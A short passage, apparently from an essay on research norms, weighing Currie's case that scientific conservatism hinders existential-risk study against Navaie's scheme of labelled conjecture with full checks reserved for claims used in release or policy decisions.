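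Currie's argument is informal, and he does not measure how much conservatism hinders the study of existential risk. Speculation also brings rewards outside academic science, since a book or film about the end of the world can attract a large audience. Currie recognises that a young field will often be wrong, and that the public might then overreact or stop listening. More speculation would make this worse if readers could not tell a guess from a tested claim.

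Navaie's scheme would encourage speculation without lowering the standards for decisions. Researchers with an early idea have to label it as conjecture, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. They have to complete a full set of checks, including an attempt by outsiders to refute the result, only when someone wants to use the claim to justify releasing a system or making policy. A scientist could then publish a strange idea about how a new technology might fail, and a government could pay for a small study of it, long before anyone had enough evidence to ban the technology or declare it safe.
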